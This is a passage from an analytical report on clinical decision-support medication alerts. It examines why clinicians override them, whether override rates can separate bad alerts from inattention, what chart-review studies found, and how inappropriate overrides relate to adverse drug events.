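An override can look like inattention when the person who sees the alert has little power to act on it. On the three English cardiology wards mentioned earlier, Bell and colleagues observed that senior doctors generally decided what to prescribe during ward rounds, and junior doctors or nurses entered the orders. The senior doctors were often unaware of the alerts their decisions triggered.

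Prescribers overrode 80% of 56 alerts on ward rounds and 51% of 63 at other times. The study's results therefore show an overall override rate of 65% for 119 alerts, but its abstract reports 69% for 199 alerts.

The difference was greatest for an alert that prompted prescribers to assess the patient's risk of blood clots. They overrode it 14 times out of 15 on ward rounds, but 6 times out of 19 elsewhere. Many of the overrides on rounds were probably postponements, because junior doctors had no time for the assessment before the round moved on to the next patient and usually did it in the afternoon.

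The interruptions still contributed to a prescribing error. The clot alert appeared with every drug ordered until someone completed the assessment, and the doctor had to select an override option for the order to go through. One junior doctor, who admitted to sometimes clicking without looking, failed to select an override, so the patient's potassium replacement was never prescribed.

A junior doctor in Newton's study described the lack of authority: "someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it". Cho and colleagues had a related problem in Boston, where they left physician assistants out of one comparison because they couldn't tell whether the supervising physicians had seen the alerts.

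### The 39-fold overdose in San Francisco

The best-known case of alert fatigue happened at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where Wachter works. In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, he explains that a doctor ordered a common antibiotic for a young patient without realizing that the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of milligrams. The resulting dose was 39 times too high. The doctor clicked past an overdose alert, and a pharmacist then clicked past another.

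The order went to a robot that packages pills. A pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed the mistake at that point, according to technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog, Rough Type. A nurse then gave all 39 pills to the patient, who survived. In GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), Wachter recalls her telling him that she had thought "what a good kid he is" for taking them.

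The case is strong evidence that clinicians can miss a warranted alert. The warning was correct and the danger extreme, so it is hard to believe that either the doctor or the pharmacist understood the alert and still judged the dose acceptable. According to AHRQ's primer, colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", much as the Australian doctors learned to skip theirs.

People who blame the alerts can cite the same facts. UCSF's doctors received about 30,000 alerts a month, and its pharmacists received 160,000. Wachter argues that every unnecessary alert is dangerous because it makes people less likely to notice the next one that matters. In his account, the doctor and pharmacist had stopped paying attention because the hospital had taught them that alerts were seldom worth reading.

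The two sides can therefore agree about what happened but disagree about how to prevent it. If overload was the cause, the doctor might have read the warning in a month with far fewer alerts. If the doctor was clicking out of habit or following colleagues' advice, removing useless alerts might have made little difference for some time. A single case can't settle the disagreement or show how often clinicians miss such warnings.

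Wachter recommends removing any alert that people always click past. A hospital would have to apply that rule carefully. If its staff had stopped reading overdose alerts, they would click past the correct ones too, and the hospital could remove a warning like the one that both the doctor and the pharmacist missed.

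## The view that an override rate cannot tell the two apart

Other researchers argue that the override rate can't show whether bad alerts or inattentive clinicians are to blame, because it depends on both the quality of the alerts and the attention of the clinicians. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, write that an override does not necessarily indicate fatigue, inattention or unsafe care, since it may also reflect a duplicate message, bad timing or a justified decision.

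People who take this view don't have to reject the other two. Bad alerts could explain the overrides at one hospital and inattention could explain the overrides at another, even if both hospitals report the same rate.

### One rate from three unknowns

The override rate depends on three quantities:

override rate = w × m + (1 − w) × u

Here w is the share of alerts that are warranted (the positive predictive value), m is the share of warranted alerts that clinicians override, and u is the share of unwarranted alerts that they override. A perfectly attentive clinician would have an m of zero and a u of 100%. A clinician who never reads alerts would have an m and u that are about equal.

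In a hypothetical example, 5% of alerts at Hospital A are warranted, and doctors override 20% of those and 95% of the rest. At Hospital B, 40% are warranted, and doctors override 86% of those and 95% of the rest. The override rate is 91.25% at Hospital A and 91.4% at Hospital B.

| Per 10,000 alerts | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted and overridden | 100 | 3,440 |
| Warranted and accepted | 400 | 560 |
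| Unwarranted and overridden | 9,025 | 5,700 |
| Unwarranted and accepted | 475 | 300 |
| Total overridden | 9,125 | 9,140 |

Doctors wrongly override 1% of all alerts at Hospital A and 34% at Hospital B. Hospital A mainly needs better alert rules, but Hospital B has a much more dangerous problem because its doctors miss most of the warnings that matter.

The acceptance rate is no more informative, since it is just 100% minus the override rate. More than half of the alerts that doctors accept at Hospital A are unwarranted, and some of the patients involved may have lost a drug they needed. If doctors there began to accept more of the unwarranted alerts, the override rate would fall and care would get worse. Ancker and colleagues, who did not review patients' charts, acknowledged that they couldn't conclude that lower override rates would mean fewer inappropriate overrides.

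When few alerts are warranted, changes in attention also barely affect the override rate. If the doctors at Hospital A stopped reading alerts and overrode 95% of them, whether warranted or not, the override rate would rise by less than four points, but the number of warranted alerts overridden would nearly quintuple, from 100 to 475.

The override rate does set some limits on how many warranted alerts doctors could be overriding, if a hospital knows roughly how many of its alerts are warranted. At an override rate of 91%, doctors accept 9% of alerts. If 40% are warranted, doctors must be wrongly overriding at least 31 of every 100 alerts. But if only 5% are warranted, the same rate is possible whether doctors heed every warranted alert or none.

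Published studies suggest that the problem is real. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* compiles studies of interaction alerts in which the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate varies from 0% to 95% from study to study, a much wider range than that of the override rates. Some of that spread must come from differences in the reviewers' criteria.

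### What fatigue should look like in the data

If the override rate can't measure alert fatigue, researchers need another measure. Ray and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews for a definition of alert fatigue that could be used to tell whether it was present. They found one, in a review of intensive care alerts by Kane-Gill and colleagues, which used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. Ten of the 22 reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

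The number of alerts is a poor substitute because it measures what clinicians receive, not how they respond. It also depends on the unit of counting. *Clinical Decision Support Stewardship* (Chaparro, Beus and colleagues, 2022) describes a comparison of six American children's health systems in which nurses had the most alerts per 100 orders, but pharmacists had the most per working day, about three times as many as other staff.

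Kane-Gill and colleagues suggested that future studies count inappropriate overrides and separately measure clinicians' mental workload or desensitization. Ray and colleagues argued that clinicians too fatigued to distinguish between alerts would override every type at a similar rate. The type with the most relevant alerts would then have the most inappropriate overrides. In the formula, m and u would be equal, so the share of warranted alerts would no longer affect the override rate.

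Ray and colleagues apply this reasoning to an earlier study of outpatient alerts, in which override rates varied considerably by alert type. Interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. They suggest that clinicians may have underestimated these alerts in particular, either because they misjudged them or because the alerts were badly designed. If so, showing an interaction's severity more clearly might help more than making the alerts more selective, which could also remove warnings that patients need.

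The argument is useful but inconclusive, because override rates could be similar without any fatigue if nearly all alerts of every type were unwarranted. For example, if 3% of allergy alerts and 6% of dose alerts were warranted, doctors as attentive as those at Hospital A would override 93% of the allergy alerts and 91% of the dose alerts.

Fatigue could also produce different override rates if it sets in separately for each type of alert, as the definition in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* implies. A physician might then ignore duplicate warnings that appear daily and still read a rare warning about pregnancy.

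Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. The fall has to last because a busy season could lower the rate temporarily. They call the proposal hypothetical and say researchers still need to test it, partly by checking whether such falls follow increases in the number of alerts or in mental workload.

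The measure could fail if researchers calculate it across all alerts and most of those alerts are unwarranted. Doctors at Hospital A respond correctly to 9,425 of 10,000 alerts, counting justified overrides as correct. If they stopped reading the alerts and overrode them all, they would respond correctly to 9,500. The measure would improve slightly even though the doctors now missed every warranted alert. The rate for warranted alerts alone would fall from 80% to zero.

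The measure also needs a baseline from before fatigue set in, which the New York health centers, for example, may not have had.

### Judging the alert and the response separately

In 2012 Allison McCoy of Vanderbilt University and her colleagues published a framework that does not rely on the override rate. Reviewers read the patient's record and judge whether the software should have shown the alert and whether the clinician responded appropriately. Each alert then falls into one of four groups.

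| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alert | Success | Nonadherence |
| Inappropriate alert | Justifiable override | Unintended adverse consequence |

Obeying a mistaken alert can have an unintended adverse consequence, such as a doctor stopping a drug that the patient needs, but an ordinary log would record this as an acceptance. The log would also record both justifiable overrides and nonadherence as overrides, although the first is good care and the second may be dangerous.

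McCoy's team tested the framework on 487 drug alerts for patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Clinicians initially overrode 400 of the alerts (82%), according to HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success*. The reviewers judged that the software was right to show 391 of the 487. Because clinicians did not override the other 87 alerts, they must have overridden at least 304 appropriate ones, which seems alarming.

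Yet the reviewers judged only 82 of the 487 responses (17%) inappropriate. Timing probably explains much of the difference, because the framework considers how urgently the clinician needed to act. Clinicians changed or stopped 228 of the drugs within 24 hours. Changes made before the patient went home came a median of 13 hours after the alert. A doctor who closed the alert at night and lowered the dose the next morning could have given good care.

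This result also shows why w must count only warranted alerts, not every alert that was appropriate to display. Using McCoy's 80% as w would imply that clinicians had overridden more than three-quarters of warranted alerts, which would greatly overstate the danger.

The judgements themselves are uncertain. McCoy's reviewers agreed on 85% of the alerts and 78% of the responses before they resolved their disagreements. The second figure is not far above chance, since two reviewers who each labelled 17% of the responses inappropriate at random would have agreed on about 72% of them.

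Chart review is also expensive. Chaparro and colleagues note that it generally requires clinicians who know enough about the context to judge each response. Machine learning has reduced the work for some kinds of alert, but few hospitals had adopted it by 2022.

### How to measure the three quantities

A hospital can estimate w, m and u by reviewing a random sample of all its alerts, including the accepted ones. Many studies review only overrides. Alsaidan and colleagues judged the alert and the response separately at the two Riyadh hospitals, as McCoy's framework recommends, but sampled only alerts that physicians had overridden.

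Leaving out the accepted alerts can make m almost impossible to estimate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians accepted 40% of interaction alerts, and reviewers judged about 32% of the sampled overrides inappropriate. If that share applied to all the overrides, about 19% of all alerts would have been warranted but overridden. Clinicians would then have overridden anywhere from about a third of the warranted alerts, if every accepted alert was warranted, to all of them, if none was.

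Park and colleagues reviewed both overridden and apparently accepted alerts in Seoul, and their results give values of about 7% for w, 54% for m and 96% for u. The value for m is imprecise because it comes from only 28 warranted alerts. Such small numbers are hard to avoid when warranted alerts are rare. A random sample of 400 alerts from Hospital A would contain about 20 warranted ones. If doctors had overridden four of those, the 95% confidence interval for m would run from about 6% to 44%.

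Researchers can use test cases whose correct answers they know. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each list of medicines contained one serious mistake. For some patients the software warned about the mistake, for others it warned about a safe medicine instead, and for the rest it gave no warnings.

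The students overrode only 8.3% of the correct alerts, but they obeyed 64.3% of the false ones and left out a safe medicine, even though they could look up each drug in a reference work linked to the alert. Their m was therefore about 8% and their u about 36%. If doctors behaved like this at a hospital where 5% of alerts were warranted, the override rate would be only 34%, and about 61% of all alerts would lead them to withhold a drug unnecessarily.

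Hospital doctors would probably behave differently. The students had little experience with electronic prescribing, and the researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate. Nine patients are also too few to cause much fatigue. A hospital could run similar tests with its own staff in a training version of its software, though people who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

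In the same experiment, students missed 49% of the prescribing mistakes when they knew the software wasn't checking, but 78% when it appeared to be checking and failed to warn them. Some had evidently relied on the software to find mistakes for them, a danger that no override rate measures.

Another approach is to follow one alert over time without changing it. If its quality stays the same, a lasting change in the response has to come from the clinicians or their working conditions. In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) did this at UCLA Health with an alert that appeared when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested at least mild depression. The data covered 55,649 office visits with 418 physicians over 41 months.

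At first, physicians responded to the alert at 50% to 60% of these visits each month. In June 2019 the average number of other alerts per visit rose from 0.6 to 1.2, and the response rate then gradually declined. The decline began before a major software upgrade that November and before the pandemic. After adjustment for patient and physician characteristics, the odds of a response were 62% lower among physicians who had seen more than 720 alerts in the previous 90 days than among those who had seen fewer than 125. The results were similar when the analysis removed fixed differences between physicians.

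This is much better evidence of fading attention than a high override rate, but it doesn't show that patients received worse care. Murad and colleagues counted only clicks inside the alert, and physicians could diagnose and treat depression without touching it because it didn't interrupt them. Showing that m had risen would require checking whether patients who needed treatment became less likely to get it.

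### Why hospitals still track the rate

The main argument for using the override rate is that it takes almost no effort to collect, because the software already records responses to alerts. AMIA, the American professional association for medical informatics, recommends tracking it. AMIA's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) advises hospitals to form a working group that uses override rates and users' feedback to find alerts to delete or edit.

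The ambiguity matters less when override rates are used to choose which alerts to review. An alert that staff override 99% of the time rarely changes what they do, whether they have judged it useless or stopped reading it, so somebody should review it in either case. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how a Mayo Clinic team found its most overridden alerts with the clinic's existing reporting tools. The team's expert panel could review those alerts in one session, whereas reading the charts behind every alert would have taken far longer.

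A high override rate can't show what to do with an alert. For example, the Mayo alert about isolation precautions had a high override rate partly because bedside nurses thought it was outside their job, but infection control staff wanted it to find patients with the wrong precautions. The team recommended a silent version for those staff alone. If the clinic had deleted every alert with a high override rate, it would have lost a useful list of these patients.

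Chaparro and colleagues recommend other simple screens. A hospital can look for patients who set off far more alerts than others, often because their records are unusual in a way the rule's designers did not anticipate. It can also look for clinicians who receive a particular alert much more often than their colleagues, which often means the alert doesn't fit their work.

Screening by override rate finds only alerts that clinicians reject, so it misses false alerts that they accept. The false alerts in the Australian experiment had an override rate of about 36%, which most hospitals would consider excellent. A hospital that inspected only its most overridden alerts would leave such an alert in place, even if the alert was causing doctors to withhold safe drugs.

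## What reviewers find when they check overrides against patient records

Reviewers read patient records to judge whether clinicians were right to override alerts, because a log of responses can't show this. They usually find more than half of the overrides appropriate, but their verdicts vary greatly between alert types, and sometimes between teams that looked at the same alerts.

### How reviewers judge an override

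Researchers usually review a sample of overrides because reading every chart would take too long. They write separate criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines, earlier studies and the experience of doctors, pharmacists and nurses. In one set of criteria for intensive care, an override was appropriate if the patient was receiving the drug only for comfort and at a reasonable dose, or had been taking it at home with no recorded bad reaction.

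Two reviewers then usually read each chart independently, and a third settles any disagreement. Researchers report how well the first two agreed as Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. If two reviewers each judge 80% of overrides appropriate, they would agree on 68% of cases by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 92%, κ is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.75.

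Reviewers can also judge whether an alert's content is appropriate separately from whether it is relevant to the patient. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) did this at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*.

### Results by type of alert

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies, in which reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The lowest figure comes from the kidney-function alerts that Cho's team reviewed in Boston. The highest comes from overrides of warnings for outpatients whose records listed anaphylaxis, a potentially fatal allergic reaction, to the drug the doctor ordered.

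Fifteen of the 23 studies report a rate of appropriate overrides. The table shows the range of these rates for each type of alert, using the studies that report alert types separately.

| Alert type | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Allergy | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82–98% |
| Preferred-drug substitution | 57–83% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 12–88% |
| Patient's age | 14–57% |
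| Drug-drug interaction | 0–84% |

The review's abstract gives 95% as the upper limit for interaction alerts, but no study it lists reports a figure above 84%. The lower limit of 0% is also misleading because it comes from *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), which examined only overrides that clinicians had explained by choosing "Inaccurate warning". Only 15 of these involved interaction alerts. The next lowest figure is 12%.

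In every study, reviewers judged most overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts appropriate. This supports the view that those alerts are at fault, and fits the evidence about outdated allergy lists and deliberate double orders. For interaction and kidney alerts, results vary too much between studies to say whether clinicians are generally right to override them.

The 15 studies are also not fully independent. David Bates, a physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, co-authored 12 of them, and most of those took place in his hospital network. Teams with less in common might disagree even more.

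### Two verdicts on the same interaction alerts

In an outpatient study led by Nanji, reviewers examined 600 overrides and judged 53% of them appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy alerts, but only 12% for interaction alerts and 12% for kidney alerts. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, however, reviewers judged 68.2% of overrides of interaction alerts appropriate.

Both teams reviewed alerts from the same pool. A conference paper by Slight, Nanji and colleagues, *Overrides of Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Primary Care Clinics*, breaks down Nanji's 157,483 alerts by type. It lists 24,849 interaction alerts and 14,966 overrides, the same totals from which Slight's team drew its sample.

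Sampling is unlikely to explain the difference. Slight's team reviewed only the clinicians with the highest override rates, and if these were the most careless, their figure should have been lower than Nanji's. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. If Nanji's 600 overrides were spread evenly over the eight types of alert, about 75 involved interactions, and the 95% confidence interval around 12% would run from about 6% to 21%.

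The criteria probably mattered more. Slight's panel first rejected any override where the drug combination was too dangerous. The team checked only afterwards whether clinicians had done the promised monitoring, and the panel did not reject overrides for missing it. Clinicians had carried out the intended action in 214 of the 338 overrides the panel approved. Approving only those 214 would lower the approved share of the whole sample from 68% to 43%.

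Nanji's team developed its criteria through detailed chart reviews, so it may have expected clinicians to follow through. This could explain much of the gap, but 43% is still well above 12%.

The rest may come from reviewers' opinions about particular dangers. Slight's panel rejected 45 overrides because the drugs, such as sildenafil and the prostate drug tamsulosin, could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. It rejected another 34 because of the risk of serotonin syndrome, a reaction to too much of the brain chemical serotonin that can occur when a patient takes certain antidepressants with migraine drugs. A panel that considered both risks acceptable would have approved 84% of the overrides instead of 68%.

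Reviewers also disagreed about overrides of the kidney alerts. Nanji's reviewers approved 12% of them, while Cho and colleagues approved 29.4% in the same hospital system over the same three years.

Each team nevertheless reported excellent agreement between its own reviewers (κ = 0.89 in Nanji's study and 0.84 in Slight's). A high κ means that two reviewers applied the criteria in the same way, but another group of experts could still reject those criteria.

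The choice of criteria strongly affects how dangerous the overrides look. Of every 100 interaction alerts shown, clinicians overrode 60, and they were wrong to do so in about 53 cases by Nanji's criteria but only about 19 by Slight's.

### Why most overrides can be right while clinicians miss most warranted alerts

A later study, *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018), examined three years of alerts at the 793-bed hospital mentioned earlier. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of the alerts, or nearly 340,000. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate, which might suggest that clinicians were handling the alerts reasonably well.

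The same numbers can also support a much less comfortable conclusion. Of every 100 alerts, clinicians overrode about 73. If 40% of those overrides were inappropriate, clinicians wrongly overrode 29 alerts. They accepted the other 27. Even if all 27 were warranted, there were 56 warranted alerts in total, and clinicians heeded fewer than half of them:

26.7 / (26.7 + 29.3) = 48%

This estimate of the share of warranted alerts that clinicians heeded is an upper limit, because clinicians accept some alerts they should have overridden. If only half of the accepted alerts were warranted, the share would be 31%.

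The calculation assumes that the reviewers were right, that their sample was typical, and that an alert was warranted whenever the override was inappropriate. It also assumes that clinicians followed the alerts logged as accepted. If some clinicians later re-ordered the same drug, as doctors in Seoul often did, the limit would be lower.

A more serious problem is that the 73.3% override rate and the 60% approval rate seem to describe different alerts. The override rate covers allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers approved 96.5%, 62% and 98% of those overrides respectively, so the average for these three types must be above 60%. The 60% figure must also include other alerts in the study, such as those about the patient's age (26.4% approved) and kidney function (2.2%). The plain average of all six types is 61%, so the researchers may have weighted each type about equally,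 regardless of how often it appeared.

It is safer to calculate a separate limit for each type.

| Alert type | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged inappropriate | Largest possible share of warranted alerts heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 81.9% | 3.5% | 86% |
| Drug-drug interaction | 68.2% | 38% | 55% |
| Duplicate drug | 51.9% | 2% | 98% |

The 48% is therefore not a reliable limit for the whole hospital. Clinicians may have missed nearly half, or more, of the warranted interaction alerts, but the limits for the other two types are too high to be informative. For example, if only one in ten accepted allergy alerts was warranted, clinicians heeded 39% of the warranted ones rather than 86%.

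Reviewing accepted alerts as well as overrides removes much of this uncertainty. In the Seoul sample, Park and colleagues judged 340 of 355 overrides (96%) justified, but physicians had overridden 15 of the 28 warranted alerts.

The Seoul results also suggest that a logged acceptance is very weak evidence that an alert was warranted. Reviewers found that 7.7% of the apparently accepted alerts were warranted, compared with 7% of the overridden ones. If physicians had accepted alerts because they were relevant, the first figure should have been much higher.

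The reviewers in Seoul agreed less well than those in Boston. κ was 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the physician responded appropriately. κ is often low when one answer is rare, because it discounts the agreement reviewers would reach by chance if they mostly gave the usual answer. But the rare answer matters most here. If the reviewers had classed five of the 15 missed alerts as unwarranted, the share of warranted alerts missed would have fallen from 54% to 43%. The study also left out interaction alerts, so it can't resolve the disagreement between Nanji's and Slight's teams.

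### Overrides and injuries in intensive care

Not every inappropriate override harms the patient, so researchers have followed patients after overrides to measure how often harm occurs. Most of this work has been done in intensive care, where patients receive many risky drugs and staff keep close records of their condition.

In *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, Wong, Amato and Seger (2017) looked back at more than 47,000 overridden alerts and found that the great majority of overrides were appropriate and caused no harm. They identified only seven adverse drug events, and such events were more likely after an inappropriate override.

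Brigham and Women's Hospital had built its own ordering system and refined the alerts over many years. In 2015 it switched to a commercial system with purchased alert rules. The same team then studied two medical, two surgical and two neurological intensive care units from July 2016 to April 2017. This time the researchers planned the study in advance.

The new system showed 24,231 alerts of the five types the team studied. Clinicians overrode 88.5% of them, but the rate was 97.1% for kidney alerts and only 2.3% for alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. The team selected particular alerts within each type, such as exact allergy matches and interactions that affect heart rhythm, which left 2,448 overrides. Two pharmacists judged 81.6% of these appropriate.

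*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* lists the results for both systems. The earlier study used alerts from 2009 to 2011.

| Alert type | Old system: overridden | Old system: overrides appropriate | New system: overridden | New system: overrides appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46.3% | 94% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Drug-drug interaction | 56.3% | 84% | 91.9% | 82% |
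| Patient's age | 87.1% | 57% | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% | 27% | 97.1% | 87.5% |

The share of kidney alert overrides that were appropriate rose sharply on the new system because the alerts had become worse, not because clinicians had become better at handling them. About half of the kidney overrides that the team reviewed on the new system were for electrolytes such as potassium chloride. The old system had not shown these alerts. The reviewers considered them insignificant, so clinicians were right to override them.

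The age alerts show the opposite effect. Reviewers judged 18 of the 21 overrides inappropriate, the highest share for any alert type, but clinicians had accepted nearly all the other age alerts. A hospital that ranked its alerts by the share of inappropriate overrides would rank the age alerts as its biggest problem, although clinicians followed them far more often than any other type.

The pharmacists' agreement may also be lower than reported. They agreed on 92.1% of the overrides, and the team gave a κ of 0.89. But if each pharmacist approved about 82% of the overrides, the formula gives a κ of about 0.74. That is still good agreement, and the team may have calculated κ differently.

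Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and the researchers identified 56 adverse drug events among them. They reported 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times higher after an inappropriate override.

These rates are unweighted averages across the five types of alert, so applying them to the 1,636 overrides would give about 86 events, far more than the 56 that the team found. For example, there were 30.8 events per 100 inappropriate overrides of kidney alerts and 11.4 per 100 for interaction alerts. Both count equally in the average, even though the study reviewed six times as many overrides of interaction alerts.

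If patients received the drug about equally often in every group, the rates for each type suggest that roughly three-fifths of the 56 events followed inappropriate overrides, which made up less than a fifth of all overrides. The rest followed overrides that the reviewers had judged appropriate, so some patients were harmed, or possibly harmed, even though the decision to give the drug was reasonable.

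Only four of the 56 events were definite, meaning that nothing but the drug could have caused them. Three of the four followed alerts for exact allergy matches, including a reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin. The other 52 could have had another cause. Confusion in an intensive care patient, for example, may come from a sedative or from the illness itself.

Many of the events were also abnormal measurements with no visible injury. The researchers counted a QTc above 500 milliseconds as an adverse drug event. QTc is an interval on the heart tracing, and a long one raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. Long QTc intervals accounted for 36 of the 50 events the researchers classed as serious.

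This definition probably exaggerates the link between inappropriate overrides and harm. The pharmacists judged each override partly on the patient's QTc before treatment. A patient who starts with a long QTc is more likely to have the override judged inappropriate, and also more likely to exceed 500 milliseconds whatever the doctor prescribes. The adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness wouldn't remove this effect.

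The study's only life-threatening event shows how hard it can be to tell whether an override caused harm. A patient arrived with a QTc of 535 milliseconds, already above the threshold. A clinician overrode an alert and added the antidepressant trazodone to the HIV drug ritonavir, while the patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient's heart stopped, and he or she died a few days later. The drugs may have contributed, but the QTc was dangerously long before the override.

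The reviewers who judged whether the drug had caused an injury did not know whether the pharmacists had approved the override, so they could not adjust their verdicts to match.

### Whether other studies also link overrides to harm

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* lists five other studies that examined harm, and all five found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones. In one, a study of high-dose alerts in intensive care, the rates were 5.0 and 1.3 per 100.

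The difference was smaller in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020). The study covered inpatients and outpatients from April 2016 to March 2017 at an academic health center with a newly introduced record system. Clinicians overrode 95.7% of 16,011 alerts about dangerous drug interactions. The researchers reviewed all 193 overrides of the most severe interactions, which the center had previously designated as hard stops, and a random sample of 371 others.

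Reviewers found that only one of the 193 overrides of the most severe interaction alerts was appropriate, compared with 68.7% of the others. The most severe alerts made up about a third of the reviewed sample but barely 1% of all overrides, so the published overall figure of 45.4% gives them too much weight. Weighting the two groups by their actual shares of all overrides gives about 68%, so most overrides in this study were appropriate too.

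When an override led to the patient receiving the drug, adverse drug events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides (about 20 events) and 4.3% of appropriate ones (about nine). A twofold difference based on 29 events is weaker evidence than the sixfold difference in intensive care, but the direction is the same.

Together, these results suggest that the appropriateness judgements are unlikely to be arbitrary, since reviewers can evidently identify a group of overrides after which patients do worse. The studies can't establish how many of these patients would have escaped harm if the clinician had heeded the alert. Some would have been too ill to benefit, and others would have received a substitute drug with its own risks.

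### Hindsight, and reviews made at the time

A reviewer who reads a chart months later may know what happened to the patient. The decision to override a bleeding alert looks worse in hindsight if the patient bled the next day, while a careless override can look sensible if nothing happened. Writing the review criteria in advance limits this bias, but reviewers still have to interpret the chart.

Charts also leave out much of what the clinician knew. A doctor may have discussed the risk with a specialist or the patient's family and recorded only the order. The intensive care researchers acknowledged that they might have missed factors behind a clinician's decision. Such gaps tend to make overrides look less appropriate than they were.

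At the hospital in Leuven, pharmacists reviewed overrides every day except Sunday, while patients were still being treated. According to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, they made recommendations for only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. Their acceptance is a check that a later chart review lacks, because the treating doctors agreed, before anyone knew the outcome, that something should change.

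Acceptance varied with the drugs. Doctors followed all 88 recommendations about patients due to receive two blood thinners, but only 63.5% of those about combining a statin with certain antibiotics. A pharmacist had already pointed out the problem to them, so inattention is a poor explanation for the refusals. Many of the doctors who refused probably disagreed with the pharmacist about the risk, much as the two Boston teams disagreed about interaction alerts.

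The pharmacists' 3.2% is far below the 18% of overrides that the intensive care reviewers in Boston judged inappropriate. This may be partly because the Leuven study excluded critically ill patients, who face greater danger from the same drugs. The pharmacists may also have had a higher threshold for objecting to an override, since they had to decide whether a problem was worth raising with a busy colleague, while reviewers who only fill in a form can reject an override without raising it with anyone.

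The pharmacists could have missed some problems. They had half a full-time post for this and their other medication checks. Once they had reviewed an alert for a patient, their software hid it for 14 days, so they might not have noticed if the patient's condition worsened in that time.

The Leuven researchers also did not review the alerts that doctors accepted, and the conclusion depends heavily on how many of those were warranted. Per 100 alerts, doctors wrongly overrode about three and accepted 12. If all 12 were warranted, doctors heeded 81% of the warranted alerts, but if accepted alerts were warranted no more often than overridden ones, as in Seoul, they heeded only 12%.

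### An estimate of the national cost

Estimates of the national cost of inappropriate overrides depend on results like these from a few hospitals. In *The national cost of adverse drug events*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2018) started with 40,990 adult inpatients at Brigham and Women's Hospital and their roughly 1.6 million medication orders. They used regression models to project the number of orders for 29.7 million adult US hospital discharges in 2014, and took other inputs from published research.

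In their basic model, Slight and colleagues estimated that American hospitals showed 78.8 million medication alerts in one year. They estimated that clinicians inappropriately overrode 5.5 million of these, leading to about 196,600 adverse drug events. They put the cost of treating those events at $871 million to $1.8 billion, which works out to roughly $4,400 to $9,200 per event.

The estimate assumes that inappropriate overrides were 7% of all alerts. Based on Nanji's hospital figures, the share would be 29%, or about 23 million alerts, although that calculation mixes different types of alert. Using 29% instead of 7% would roughly quadruple the projected number of injuries, a larger difference than that between the lowest and highest published costs.

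The estimate also assumes about 3.6 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and treats them as preventable. That rate is lower than those in the intensive care study and the study by Edrees and colleagues, so it isn't obviously too high. But many of the events in those studies were only possibly due to the drug, and patients might have had the same events even if their doctors had heeded the alerts. The $1.8 billion therefore doesn't measure what hospitals would save if clinicians followed more alerts, particularly since some of those additional alerts would be wrong.

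## What happens when hospitals change their alerts

Changing the alerts is a more direct test of why clinicians override them than counting overrides. If clinicians override alerts because the alerts are poor, they should accept better ones. If they have stopped paying attention, removing useless alerts should make them respond more often to those that remain, though this change may be slow if overriding has become a habit. Both causes could be present at the same hospital.

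### Why deleting alerts lowers the override rate

An override rate can fall after a change even if clinicians don't read alerts more carefully. Suppose a hospital shows 1,000 alerts a week and clinicians accept 80 of them. One rule produces 600 of the alerts, and clinicians override every one. If the hospital deletes that rule and clinicians still accept 80 of the remaining 400 alerts, the override rate falls from 92% to 80%.

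| | Alerts shown | Accepted | Overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | 1,000 | 80 | 920 | 92% |
| After, with the same attention | 400 | 80 | 320 | 80% |
| After, with less attention | 400 | 60 | 340 | 85% |

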